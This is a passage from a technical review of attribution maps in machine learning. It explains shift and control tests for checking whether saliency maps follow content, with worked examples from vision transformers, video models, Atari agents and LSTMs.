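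This map looks cleaner than any of the eight maps averaged to make it and shows no visible trace of the border. Its values still add up to 12, but the half that came from the border is now spread evenly and looks like background. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that the content accounted for the whole total.

A method that scattered values at random would give a flat 1.5 in both averages, so the two averages together distinguish a mixed map from a scattered one. They are a simple version of the many-crop fit by Yang and colleagues.

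The example is easier than a real photo because the content and border parts simply add, and because the content visits every cell equally often. With crops from a slightly larger scene, an object in the middle stays near the middle in every crop, so the in-place average has a blurred bright centre even if the map follows the content perfectly. A bright corner in that average is better evidence of an artefact than a bright centre, unless the crops move the object all the way across the frame.

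Crabbé and van der Schaar propose in-place averaging for a different purpose, to repair explanations that ought to be invariant, such as a detector for whether a concept is present in the input. On heart traces and pictures of clothing, the invariance of such detectors rose steadily with the number of shifts in the average and was perfect once it included all of them. The same operation would ruin an attribution map as an explanation because it removes whatever follows the content, but that removal is also why it works as a diagnostic.

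### Testing the method on a model that ignores position

A low moved score can come from the model or from the attribution method. Crabbé and van der Schaar separated the two causes by building models whose output doesn't change at all when the input shifts, so any score below 1 had to come from the method.

One model classified heart traces, each covering one heartbeat in 187 time steps, as normal or abnormal. The network had three convolutional layers with circular padding, followed by an average over all positions, so nothing in it depended on where the trace started. The other model had the same design in two dimensions and classified 28×28 pictures of clothing. The researchers added 10 black pixels in each direction so that the garment would stay whole when shifted. They tested all 187 cyclic shifts on each of 1,000 heart traces. On each of 500 pictures, they tested all 100 combinations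 of shifts of zero to nine pixels in the two directions.

Gradient SHAP and feature permutation stood out for failing. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at points between the input and randomly chosen baselines, and feature permutation replaces values in the input with values from other examples. Both rely on random baselines, which a shift generally changes. In one case, the model gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the shift, but the Gradient SHAP map changed visibly.

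As with integrated gradients, the baseline's pattern then stays in place when the content shifts. A simple model shows why this also happens with ablation. Let f(x) = x₁ + … + xₙ, so no cyclic shift changes the output. To ablate cell i, we replace xᵢ with the baseline value bᵢ. The output falls by xᵢ − bᵢ, so the whole map is x − b. After a cyclic shift g, the map is gx − b, but a map that moved with the content would be g(x − b) = gx − gb. Even for this model, the two are equal only if gb = b, which means the shift must leave the baseline unchanged.

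Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the general case in much the same way. If the shift moves the content of cell 3 to cell 5, ablating cell 5 afterwards should have the same effect as ablating cell 3 did before. It does, provided the baseline has the same value in both cells. Only a uniform baseline satisfies this for every cyclic shift.

This matters for any ablation that fills the removed region with the average training image. If that image is light at the top and dark at the bottom, the fill varies with height, and so will the ablation effect. A blurred copy of the input is safer because its pattern moves with the input. The proof also covers a blurred fill, except at the borders.

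Random baselines also add variation unrelated to position, because a method that draws new baselines on each run gives slightly different maps for the same input. It's worth running such a method twice on the unshifted image first. If the agreement between those two maps is only 0.8, the moved score can't be expected to exceed 0.8.

### Gradients in almost invariant models

Real models are only roughly invariant, so Crabbé and van der Schaar also built versions of the heart and clothing models that kept a separate weight for each position instead of averaging over positions. Training some of these on randomly shifted data made their output almost invariant, but their attribution maps scored considerably lower on moving with the content. Similarly, in image classifiers designed to be invariant to rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed almost invariant during training while the gradients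 stopped moving with the image.

The mathematics makes this less surprising. Suppose that f(gx) = f(x) + δ(x), where δ is a small error. Differentiating both sides gives

gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x) + ∇δ(x).

The gradient maps differ by the slope of δ, which can be steep even when δ is small. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Training on shifted copies makes the outputs agree at the training examples but does not directly limit how fast the remaining error changes between those examples.

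A model that doesn't rely on position in any important way can therefore pass an output check with nearly identical outputs and still give a gradient map that fails to move. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that a method that does well on an exactly invariant model will also do well on an approximately invariant one. They add that the scores are still usable when a model isn't invariant, but shouldn't be expected to reach 1.

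### A test on Swin

Nishankar and colleagues ran their shift test on Swin-T, a small pretrained version of Swin. Their method, HiLRP, passes a class score back through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and is designed to keep the total equal to the class score. A shift that only reorders the units in every layer reorders their shares in the same way. This is the idea behind their theorem, which they also confirmed numerically on an idealised network with cyclic shifts.

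They write that the theorem's condition holds for plain vision transformers when the shift is a whole number of patches. That seems too broad, because with learned position embeddings, moving a patch already changes its activations at the first layer.

Swin-T can't satisfy the condition either, because each merging step doubles the span of its windows, from 28 pixels in the first stage to 56, 112 and then 224. A 28-pixel shift moves the content by one window in the first stage but only half a window in the second. Only a shift of 224 pixels, the width of the whole image, would line up with the windows at every stage.

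Nishankar and colleagues shifted images by whole windows and measured how far the network itself departed from the ideal. The forward pass drifted by about 0.07. HiLRP's rank correlation was about 0.90 and fell as the drift grew, so the network probably accounts for some of the 0.10 shortfall. The gradient map's correlation was much lower at the same drift, at 0.41 to 0.61, which fits what Crabbé and van der Schaar found in their almost invariant models.

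The gap between 0.90 and 0.41 may still overstate the difference in quality. HiLRP gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes its maps less noisy, and smoother maps tend to agree better after a shift whether or not they are right. Rank correlation has the advantage that chance agreement scores zero, but it counts the order of the many dim pixels as much as that of the few bright ones. A correlation over the brightest tenth of the map would be a useful addition.

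### Methods that build equivariance in

Some methods keep only the part of the map that moves. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, do this for vision transformers. Each layer of such a network in effect multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. The gradient therefore has two terms: the matrix, and the way the matrix changes when the input changes. DAVE drops the second term, which can be large and erratic, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together to get an overall matrix W(X) for the image X. It then transforms the image slightly, recomputes the matrix, undoes the transformation and averages over many transformations τ:

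W_eq(X) = average over τ of τ⁻¹W(τX).

Finally, it multiplies the result by the pixel values. The averaging step is the shift-back average from the worked example, but with different transformations. Wróbel and colleagues used 50 samples per image, with rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction and a little noise.

DAVE's maps look much cleaner, without the grid patterns that patches tend to leave. On DeiT-III, a transformer trained on class labels, the brightest location fell on the right object in 65.8% of cases, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. On an older ViT, the gain was under two percentage points, and DAVE placed slightly less of its total attribution inside the object's box than the best competitor did (78.6% against 80.8%).

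Building equivariance into an attribution method can hide a model's real use of position. In the worked example, the shift-back average removes the 3s whether they come from the attribution method or from a model that depends on the border. Wróbel and colleagues write that the patterns they suppress contribute to the network's behaviour, but they suppress them because a pattern that is much the same for every image explains little about any one prediction. That's sensible for finding which part of a particular dog made the network answer "dog", but wrong for testing whether the network depends on where the dog is. With the house-number classifier from the first section, shifting the maps back before averaging would smear the bright region over the middle digit's neighbours.

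It also makes the moved score circular. In the example, an average over all eight shifts has a moved score of exactly 1.00 for every shift, whatever the model does. A high score from such a method is therefore evidence only about the averaging. The test needs the raw map, before any averaging. A paper that shows the shift-back average should also show the in-place average next to it.

DAVE's rotations are also limited because they move points near the centre only a little. Turning an image by 20 degrees moves a point by about 0.35 times its distance from the centre. In a 224-pixel image, that is 39 pixels at the middle of an edge, but less than one 16-pixel patch within 46 pixels of the centre. A round blob in the middle doesn't change at all. The averaging can therefore weaken an artefact in a corner, but it leaves intact a bias towards the centre, which is the bias most likely to be mistaken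 for success on photos of centred objects.

### Comparing with a map that ignores the content

Moving the content is sometimes impossible, for example when all the images have the same alignment or when a paper provides maps and object outlines without the model. The fallback is to score a content-independent map, usually a blob at the centre, on the same images. If the blob scores as well as the attribution method, the benchmark gives no evidence that the method's maps follow content. This check is weaker than a shift, because a map that reflects partly content and partly artefact can easily outscore the blob.

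The comparison matters most in the pointing game. Nishankar and colleagues ran it on a set of ImageNet photos with outlined objects. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 on four of their ten networks, and HiLRP scored 0.96 to 0.98 on most networks with windows or several resolutions. But the fixed central blob did nearly as well, and it beat every real method on two measures of overlap with the object. The objects are so large that a random point scored higher than the 0.55 Grad-CAM got on EfficientViT-B2, a network on which Grad-CAM fails.

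A worse sign is that invalid maps scored well. When Nishankar and colleagues applied an older propagation method to networks it had no rules for, the shares summed to zero instead of the class score on four of the five networks, yet the pointing scores on those four were still between 0.80 and 0.93. As an alternative, the researchers take the share of the map that falls inside the object and subtract the share of the image that the object covers. If an object covers 60% of the image and contains 75% of the map, the excess is 15 percentage points. This stops a flat map from scoring well on large objects. A central blob would still have a positive excess on centred objects, so it makes sense to subtract the share of the blob that falls inside the object instead.

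Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, made the most thorough comparison. They trained a detector for AI-made photos in online shop reviews and asked whether attribution maps could serve as evidence for its verdicts. They tested maps on 60 fully generated photos and on 200 photos in which an AI tool had altered one region, with an outline of the region. Besides 15 attribution methods, they scored random noise, a central blob and a map of the edges in the photo. The edge map depends on the photo, but like the other two it doesn't use the detector. Its score shows how well a method can do just by outlining objects.

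The edge map had the highest score in the pointing game, 0.650. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the drop in output, scored 0.605, the best result for a method with usable maps on all 200 photos. The blob scored 0.560 and noise 0.075. For average precision, which treats each pixel as a separate guess about where the edit is, the best attribution method scored 0.466, the blob 0.462, occlusion only 0.256, and noise 0.170.

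Kuturin and colleagues also tested how much the highlighted regions affected the detector's output. They blurred regions in the order given by each map and compared the drop in output with the drop from blurring in random order. Occlusion beat the random order by 0.176 on the edited photos and by 0.113 on the generated ones. The central blob had no clear advantage on the edited photos (0.037, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.098) and was slightly worse than random on the generated ones (−0.058). The blob therefore ranked second among the maps in overlap with the edits but was only about as good as a random order at finding what the detector responded to, while occlusion did well on this test despite its poor overlap.

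The blob probably did well because of where the edits were. On the 58 photos with small edits, the best method beat the blob by 0.336 to 0.290. On the eight photos with the largest edits, the blob won by 0.925 to 0.743, since a very large edit nearly always covers the centre. Eight photos is a small sample, but the geometry makes the result plausible. If a benchmark reports one score for all object sizes, that score will partly depend on how many large objects it includes.

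The comparison also depends on the model and the fill. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photos as real, and with that version no map beat the random one. With the final version, 12 of the 17 other maps beat the random one on edited photos and 8 did on generated ones. On the earlier detector, filling regions with an average colour instead of a blur turned an advantage into a disadvantage, or the reverse, for a whole family of methods.

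For each measure, Kuturin and colleagues compare a map with the best-scoring control, image by image, and accept the map only if the confidence interval for its advantage is entirely above zero. Their full set of 368 edited photos comes from 217 scenes, so they resample whole scenes there instead of single photos, which widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. The intervals for the 200-photo test don't have this correction and are probably somewhat too narrow.

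A blob is a guess about what a fixed map would look like. A stricter control averages the method's own maps over all the other images in the dataset. This average contains the typical layout of the photos and any artefact the method always adds, but no information about the image being tested. If an image's own map predicts the effect of ablation no better than this average, the map contributes nothing specific to that image.

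### Fixed maps and noise clips in video

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, used similar controls on VideoMamba, a network that processes video patches one after another and carries information forward in a running state. Their method, READ, calculates how much each patch contributed to the state that the classifier finally uses. On 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, a fixed central map scored 0.70 in the pointing game, the same as integrated gradients. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.66, READ scored 0.81, and MambaLRP, a relevance method for this type of network, scored 0.90.

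On those figures, integrated gradients and Layer-CAM look no better than the fixed central map, but they did better in a second test. Trędowicz and colleagues restored and removed patches in the order given by each map and scored the map by the difference between the two resulting curves. On the same video dataset, the central map scored 0.101, integrated gradients 0.205 and Layer-CAM 0.281. Both methods' maps highlighted something that the network used and the central map missed. A method that ties with a fixed map in the pointing game may still produce informative maps, so it is worth running an ablation test.

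A fixed map also stays the same when the network changes. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones, the maps from the four attribution methods had correlations of at most 0.06 with the originals. The central map had a correlation of 1.00 because it doesn't depend on the weights. This check takes little compute and detects an entirely fixed map, but it would miss a map with a fixed part that comes from the trained weights.

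In video, the favoured position is the first frame. VideoMamba's classifier takes its information from the end of a backward pass through the clip, so the first frame is processed last and its information fades least. Across 300 clips of human actions, each with 16 frames, Layer-CAM gave the first frame the highest score in 86.7% of clips, MambaLRP in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%. Picking a frame at random would select the first about 6% of the time.

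Real clips might have more informative openings, so Trędowicz and colleagues also ran the methods on 40 clips of pure noise. With the network trained on Something-Something, a dataset of people handling objects, the correlation between a frame's number and its score was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so scores tended to fall from the first frame to the last. For READ it was 0.07, about the same as for random maps. With the network trained on human actions, the correlation was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

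Part of READ's evenness comes from a correction that divides each frame's score by the square root of the amount that could reach the classifier from that position, whatever the frame shows. Like DAVE's averaging, this could remove a real effect, and the ablation results allow a rough check. On Something-Something, MambaLRP predicted the effect of removing and restoring whole frames better than READ did, 0.184 to 0.154, despite its strong slope on noise. READ was marginally ahead on human actions, 0.144 to 0.139, and led on instructional videos, 0.298 to 0.253. Without its corrections, READ improved to 0.174 on Something-Something and fell to 0.128 on human actions. Those corrections include several steps unrelated to the first frame, so the comparison can't isolate the positional one. But early frames do fade less in this network, and some of the slope that looks like a bias of the method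 may accurately reflect how the network treats them.

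## Reading the result, with the Breakout tunnel as the worked case

How far the map moved is only half of the result. The other half is whether the model's output changed, and the two together give four outcomes:

| Prediction | Map | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Moves | The map follows content that the model uses in both places | Which part of the moved content matters |
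| Holds | Stays | The attribution method adds a positional pattern | A saturated output may hide a changed computation, or the model may read a fixed place whose content did not change |
| Changes | Moves | The model responds to the content in both places, but its position affects the output | Other content may have entered or left the frame |
| Changes | Stays | The model uses position, and the map may be right | The moved input may be so unfamiliar that the model fails for another reason |

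Real results can fall between these rows, because a bright region may also fade or grow.

Saturation is easy to overlook. A classifier might convert a raw score z, the logit, into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If moving a cat lowers z from 8 to 5, the probability hardly seems to change, falling only from 99.97% to 99.33%. But the curve is about 20 times steeper at 5 than at 8, so the gradient of the probability can change a great deal. It's better to compare logits. For a game-playing agent, that means comparing the raw scores of all the actions, because the chosen action can stay the same while the scores change.

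Equal logits don't guarantee the same computation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same output. It also cites earlier work that altered inputs so that the attribution map changed arbitrarily while the output stayed the same.

An attribution map can also be correct when part of it stays in place after the content moves and the prediction doesn't change. Suppose eight cells all hold 1 except cell 4, which holds 4, and a model's score is ¾ of the highest value plus ¼ of the value in cell 1. The score is 3.25, and the gradient is ¾ at cell 4 and ¼ at cell 1. If the 4 moves to cell 6, the score is still 3.25, and the ¼ stays at cell 1 because the score still depends on that cell. Only moving the 4 into cell 1 reveals that dependence, by raising the score to 4. Before concluding that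 the attribution method is at fault, the researcher should put different content under the bright spot that stayed.

### The claim that agents aim at tunnels

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Once the ball has cleared a whole column, it can pass through this tunnel and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, clearing many bricks quickly. Strong neural network agents that learned the game by trial and error often open a tunnel, and researchers have described this as a strategy.

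Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used attribution maps, which this literature calls saliency maps, to study it. They blurred a small region around each point i of a frame x and measured how much the output changed:

S(i, x) = ½‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖².

Here xᵢ is the frame with the blur at i, and f(x) is either the list of action logits or the value estimate, which is the network's prediction of future points. In one game, the value map was faint at first, but 20 frames later the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

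Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether such maps show that an agent has learned to aim at tunnels. They reasoned that if it has, the saliency should follow a tunnel to a new place. They used A2C, a standard algorithm that learns action scores and a value estimate together, to train a convolutional agent for 40 million steps. Their three saliency methods were the gradient of the outputs, the blur method, and a method that masks whole objects.

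To move things, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher pause a game, edit the positions of its objects and redraw the frame. They made four changes to a frame with a bright tunnel:

- They shifted the bricks sideways and left the ball and paddle in place. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.
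- Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks.
- They reflected the brick pattern from left to right.
- They reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together.

In both reflections, the saliency around the tunnel differed from the original in pattern and strength. Atrey and colleagues concluded that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original bright region. They write that the tunnel and saliency "appear to be confounded by location". If an agent always digs in the same part of the wall, we can't tell whether saliency follows the tunnel or the location until someone moves the tunnel.

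### Where the Breakout result falls in the table

Atrey and colleagues compare the maps by eye and don't report how the agent's action scores or value estimate changed in the moved frames, so it isn't obvious which row of the table fits the result. For the full reflection, though, the formula for the blur method narrows down the possible rows.

Let g be the reflection. Blurring the reflected tunnel in the reflected frame gives the mirror image of the original blurred frame. If the agent gave the same output for every frame and its mirror image, then

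S(gi, gx) = ½‖f(gx) − f(gxᵢ)‖² = ½‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² = S(i, x),

and the map would be reflected too. A sensible agent would swap the scores for "left" and "right" in the mirrored frame, but this only reorders the list of scores and leaves the squared distance unchanged. The map was not a mirror image, so the agent's outputs must have differed between the two sides, either for the frame itself or for its blurred versions.

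The blur map was therefore probably right about this agent, which did respond differently to the two sides. The mistake was to interpret the bright region as evidence that the agent was aiming at a tunnel. This argument doesn't cover the frames in which only the bricks moved, because the tunnel's position relative to the ball also changed, which could affect even a perfectly symmetric agent.

The way agents play fits this explanation. For each brick in turn, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, removed all the others in its column, leaving an almost finished tunnel, and timed how long an agent took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have been about equally quick on the left and the right. Instead, it cleared one column in the centre very quickly, the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left more slowly, and nearly all the rest at about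 the same slow pace. It sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. In Space Invaders, where the player can shelter under three shields, removing two of them didn't change where the agent preferred to stand.

These studies used different agents. Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a memory and favoured the far left of the wall, while the agent in the *Toybox* experiment favoured the centre. Atrey and colleagues disproved the general claim that a bright tunnel means an agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but they didn't test the agent behind the original claim.

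### Moving enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player travels along a grid of tracks and avoids five enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies near the player tended to look brighter in the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. They recorded each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames. Then they moved salient enemies closer and further away and measured the saliency again. With the object-masking method, they found:

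| Enemy | Slope, ordinary play | r, ordinary play | Slope, enemy moved | r, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | −0.008 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | −0.011 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | −0.033 | −0.063 |

If nearby enemies were brighter, the slopes and correlations would be negative. The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, since the p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030 over 1,000 frames and is impossible for −0.298. If so, only enemy 4 has a notable negative correlation in ordinary play, and that correlation nearly vanished when the researchers moved the enemy themselves. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency depends on distance very weakly at best.

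That seems right for this method, although the test could have missed a small effect. The reported correlations and p-values imply only about 110 to 150 moved frames for each of enemies 2 to 5, which is too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.1.

The blur method gave a less clear result. In ordinary play, all five enemies had correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter. After the moves, only enemy 1 had a significant correlation (−0.126, p = 0.01). Enemy 1 had the largest sample because it was salient most often, which makes a weak effect of distance plausible at least for that enemy. For the gradient method, the paper reports a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero for every enemy after the moves. A real regression can't produce that combination, so these figures aren't evidence for or against an effect of distance.

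A map that followed every enemy perfectly, at constant brightness, would also give a flat slope, because the researchers measured saliency in a small box around each enemy, wherever it was. The experiment counts against the idea that the agent watches for nearby enemies, but we would need to compare whole maps to find out whether the saliency moved with the enemies.

Atrey and colleagues also ran the opposite test in Amidar, changing the content but keeping its position. The saliency map often highlighted the score display as brightly as the player, so they froze the score, randomised it, reset it to zero at intervals or made it count down. Each intervention changed how many points the agent earned, mostly because it died earlier, yet the saliency on the display hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the display, but not which numbers would harm its play.

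### Whether the moved frames are a fair test

Moved frames may be unlike anything the agent saw in training. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes states an agent reaches in its own play, states it could reach by playing differently, and states no sequence of moves can reach. A brick wall shifted sideways by a few pixels is unreachable, because bricks never move in Breakout. A mirrored pattern of missing bricks could arise in play, even if this agent never produces it, so the reflection is a fairer test than the shift.

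Unfamiliar states can badly disrupt an agent. When Witty and colleagues started an Amidar agent from a random position on the board, it mostly stood still and often died without completing any stretch of track. Its internal activations for such states were far from those for its training data. An agent trained with random starting positions earned 90% of the original agent's normal reward, so the new positions weren't harder in themselves. In a control of this kind, an attribution map from the original agent would partly reflect this disruption.

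In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six types of agent on edited Atari games and found that the disruption varies between games and agents. In Bowling, shifting the player changed no agent's score by more than 6 points. In Fishing Derby, changing the sides on which the fish appear took four of the agents from positive scores to between −84 and −98, while the other two fell only from 34 to 27 and from 32 to 20. The agent's score in the moved game is therefore an easy first check on whether the attribution maps from that game are worth interpreting.

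Atrey and colleagues answer part of this objection. They edit the game's state, and the game then renders the frame, whereas saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces images the game never renders. They class reflection as a change that preserves meaning, and they warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position, and moving the paddle to the far left, as they did, is close to that. The full reflection is safer if the ball's sideways velocity and any earlier frames in the input are reflected too.

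They also argue that if an agent has learned to recognise a tunnel, its maps should show similar saliency wherever the tunnel lies. This supports their main conclusion well, because an agent that recognises tunnels only where it usually digs them hasn't learned the general concept, even if unfamiliarity is the reason. But the argument doesn't establish whether the agent ignores tunnels on the other side or is merely confused by the new frame.

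An agent may also have good reason to treat left and right differently. The value estimate predicts the points the agent will earn with its own style of play. If it reliably sends the ball to the upper left, a tunnel on the right is worth less to it, and an accurate value map should be dimmer there.

One way to tell whether the value estimate changed for a good reason or because the frame is unfamiliar is to let the agent play on from the moved frame many times and compare its average points with the estimate. If the estimate is lower on the right and the agent does earn less there, the difference reflects the agent's abilities. If the estimate is badly wrong, unfamiliarity is the more likely explanation. Witty and colleagues made this comparison in Amidar and found that the errors were small and centred on zero in normal play, but that the network always overestimated its future points in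 the altered states.

Moving one object on its own can also reveal a dependence that a saliency map misses. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected for sensible play, but they don't show which of these objects the agent relies on. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can use it to estimate the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball travelled towards the agent. This should have made the game no harder, yet one standard agent's score fell from 19 to −15.

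### Calibrating the control on known models

If a researcher has only seen the control pass, or only seen it fail, they can't know whether it can give the other result. Running it first on models whose use of position is known tests whether it can give both.

The negative calibration model is insensitive to position, as Crabbé and van der Schaar's heart-trace and clothing classifiers are to cyclic shifts. If the attribution map does not move with the content on such a model, the cause is the attribution method or the way the researcher moved the content.

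A positive calibration model depends on position by design. One example is Kayhan and van Gemert's single-filter network, which labels a patch by the image corner it is in, so its output must change when the patch moves. A correct map should still follow the patch, because the network responds to it in at least one of the two places. This model can therefore test whether the control detects a changed prediction, but not whether it detects a map that stays in place.

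An attribution map that stays the same when the picture shifts can be right only if the model relies on a fixed part of the frame. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that would suit this test, although they didn't shift anything. They added a few "hint" pixels at the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded the expert's move, and trained agents to copy the expert. A comparison group received random hints and had to use the game itself. Both groups matched or beat human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But their maps clearly differed, and the first group's centred on the hints. If someone shifted the game picture and left the hints in place, the first group's outputs and maps should both stay the same, and the maps would be right.

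A model can get a moved score of 0.90 and still depend substantially on position. The eight-cell model with a quarter of its weight on cell 1 gets this score when the content moves by two cells.

An untrained copy of the network is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on networks known to lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights, but calls this a low bar. If the untrained copy's maps show a bright border, the border must come from the architecture or the attribution method, because the copy has learned nothing.

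*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much a test can miss even when it rejects every sham case. The test was applied to features, which are directions in a language model's activations that researchers label with a concept. It accepted a feature if the feature's strongest activations occurred unusually often with one concept, and it correctly rejected all 16 sham features, such as random directions. A second, independent test removed each accepted feature and checked whether the model's predictions of that concept suffered more than its other predictions. Those predictions suffered more for only 45% of 405 accepted features, compared with 0.5% of matched control features. Passing the first test was therefore informative, but far from proof that a feature did what its label suggested.

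Rejecting every fixed blob shows only that a control can detect the most obvious failures. The same limitation applies to the paper's sham features, which the paper notes were fairly easy to reject. A map that mixes real content with a border artefact would be a harder test. A map that passes the shift test also needs an independent check, such as ablating the highlighted content in both places.

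To measure the removal test's sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that should have affected the concept by construction. The test detected 90% of these in the two setups that used the smaller language model. In the two that used the larger one, removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the researchers couldn't show whether the test worked there. A positive calibration model for position can fail in the same way, so before using one to judge any map, it's worth confirming that its output changes when the content moves.

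## Moving the informative part of a time series or sentence

In an artificial sequence, the researcher decides which part is informative, whereas nobody knows for certain which pixels of a photograph or game frame a network ought to use. A time series can be noise except for one stretch that reveals the class, placed early, in the middle or late. An attribution method without a position bias should find that stretch equally well in each position. Crabbé and van der Schaar shifted whole heart traces in time, but here only the informative part moves, so the test creates no seam and cuts nothing off.

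### An early, a middle and a late signal

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran this test on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Each sample had 100 time steps with 100 features per step, filled with random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researchers added 1 to the cells in one block, the box, for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The box lay in steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. The attribution map was the absolute gradient of the class score with respect to each cell.

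They scored each map by comparing it with the absolute values in the sample. They added up the smaller of the two values in each cell and divided by the sum of the larger values. The table gives this score, followed by the network's accuracy, which would be 50% from guessing.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000, 53.4% | 0.000, 98.6% | 0.019, 100% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000, 50.7% | 0.000, 53.2% | 0.013, 100% |
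| LSTM, max pooling | 0.002, 99.9% | 0.001, 100% | 0.002, 100% |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 0.007, 99.9% | 0.038, 100% | 0.033, 99.9% |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.048, 100% | 0.048, 100% | 0.045, 100% |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 0.103, 100% | 0.124, 100% | 0.110, 100% |

The plain LSTM classifies from its output at the last step. The pooling and self-attention versions combine the outputs from all steps by taking the largest value, the mean or a learned weighted average. Using a bidirectional LSTM, which also processes the sequence backwards, didn't help, probably because the classifier uses the last step, where the backward processing has only just begun.

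The best scores, 0.10 to 0.12, may be about as high as a map can get, because the divisor includes the noise outside the box. If the box filled a tenth of the cells, a map with 1s on the box and 0s elsewhere would score only about 0.09. The plain LSTM's maps were poor on a second measure, the distance from an ideal map, where an entirely blank map scores exactly 1. The LSTM scored 1.006 on the early box and 0.985 on the late one, so its best map was barely better than a blank one.

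### Why gradients to early steps shrink

An LSTM updates its memory c and its output h at step t by

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ and hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ),

where c̃ₜ is the new content. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. They set how much old memory the network keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it puts out. The class score S depends on the output at the last step T, so the gradient for an earlier input xₜ is

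∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ ⋯ ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ.

Each further step back adds a factor to the bracket. Ismail and colleagues expand that factor and find that the terms with weight matrices die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue is below 1. This leaves roughly

∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ ≈ oₜ(1 − tanh²(cₜ))fₜ.

None of the three parts exceeds 1, so the product shrinks towards zero as the steps add up.

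This approximation probably overstates the decay. The memory also passes directly from one step to the next, and on that path each step multiplies it only by the forget gate f. The output gate and the tanh enter once, at the end. If f stays constant, a gradient passed back 70 steps along this path shrinks to f⁷⁰ of its size, which is 0.0006 for f = 0.9 but 0.49 for f = 0.99. Whether the gradient to early steps vanishes therefore depends on the gates the LSTM has learned.

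### A forgotten signal or a missed one

The forget gate shrinks an early input's contribution to the memory by the same factor as its gradient. An attribution map that is dark over the early steps may therefore be right, because the network may have forgotten those inputs. Checking accuracy on the early-signal data can show whether it has.

On the early box, the plain LSTM was right 53.4% of the time, little better than guessing. It wasn't using the box, so a map score of zero is no evidence against the gradient method. The middle box is better evidence, because the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time there. The signal reached the output, but the map still scored 0.000. Since the map scores look the same in both cases, readers need the accuracy column to tell whether the model failed to use the box or the map failed to show it.

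A network can rely on a box whose gradients are almost invisible, as a simple linear score shows. The score gives weight 0.1 to each of 1,600 cells in a middle box (40 steps by 40 features) and weight 1 to each of the 3,000 cells in the last 30 steps. The box moves the score up or down by 160, depending on the class. The late cells contain only noise, which largely cancels out in the sum and contributes a standard deviation of about 55. The score therefore has the right sign about 99.8% of the time, although the gradient map is ten times brighter on the noise than on the box.

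The map in this example is correct about single cells, since changing one late cell moves the score ten times as much as changing one box cell. It is wrong only if read as showing where the evidence lies. Ablating whole stretches would show that, because replacing the box with fresh noise would cut accuracy to 50%, while replacing the last 30 steps with fresh noise would leave it unchanged.

The mean-pooling row shows a similar problem, although no forgetting is involved. Accuracy was at least 99.9% for all three boxes, but the map score was 0.007 for the early box and 0.038 for the middle one. Max pooling's three scores are nearly equal because its maps were about equally bad at all three positions, so equal scores across positions count in a method's favour only if they are also good.

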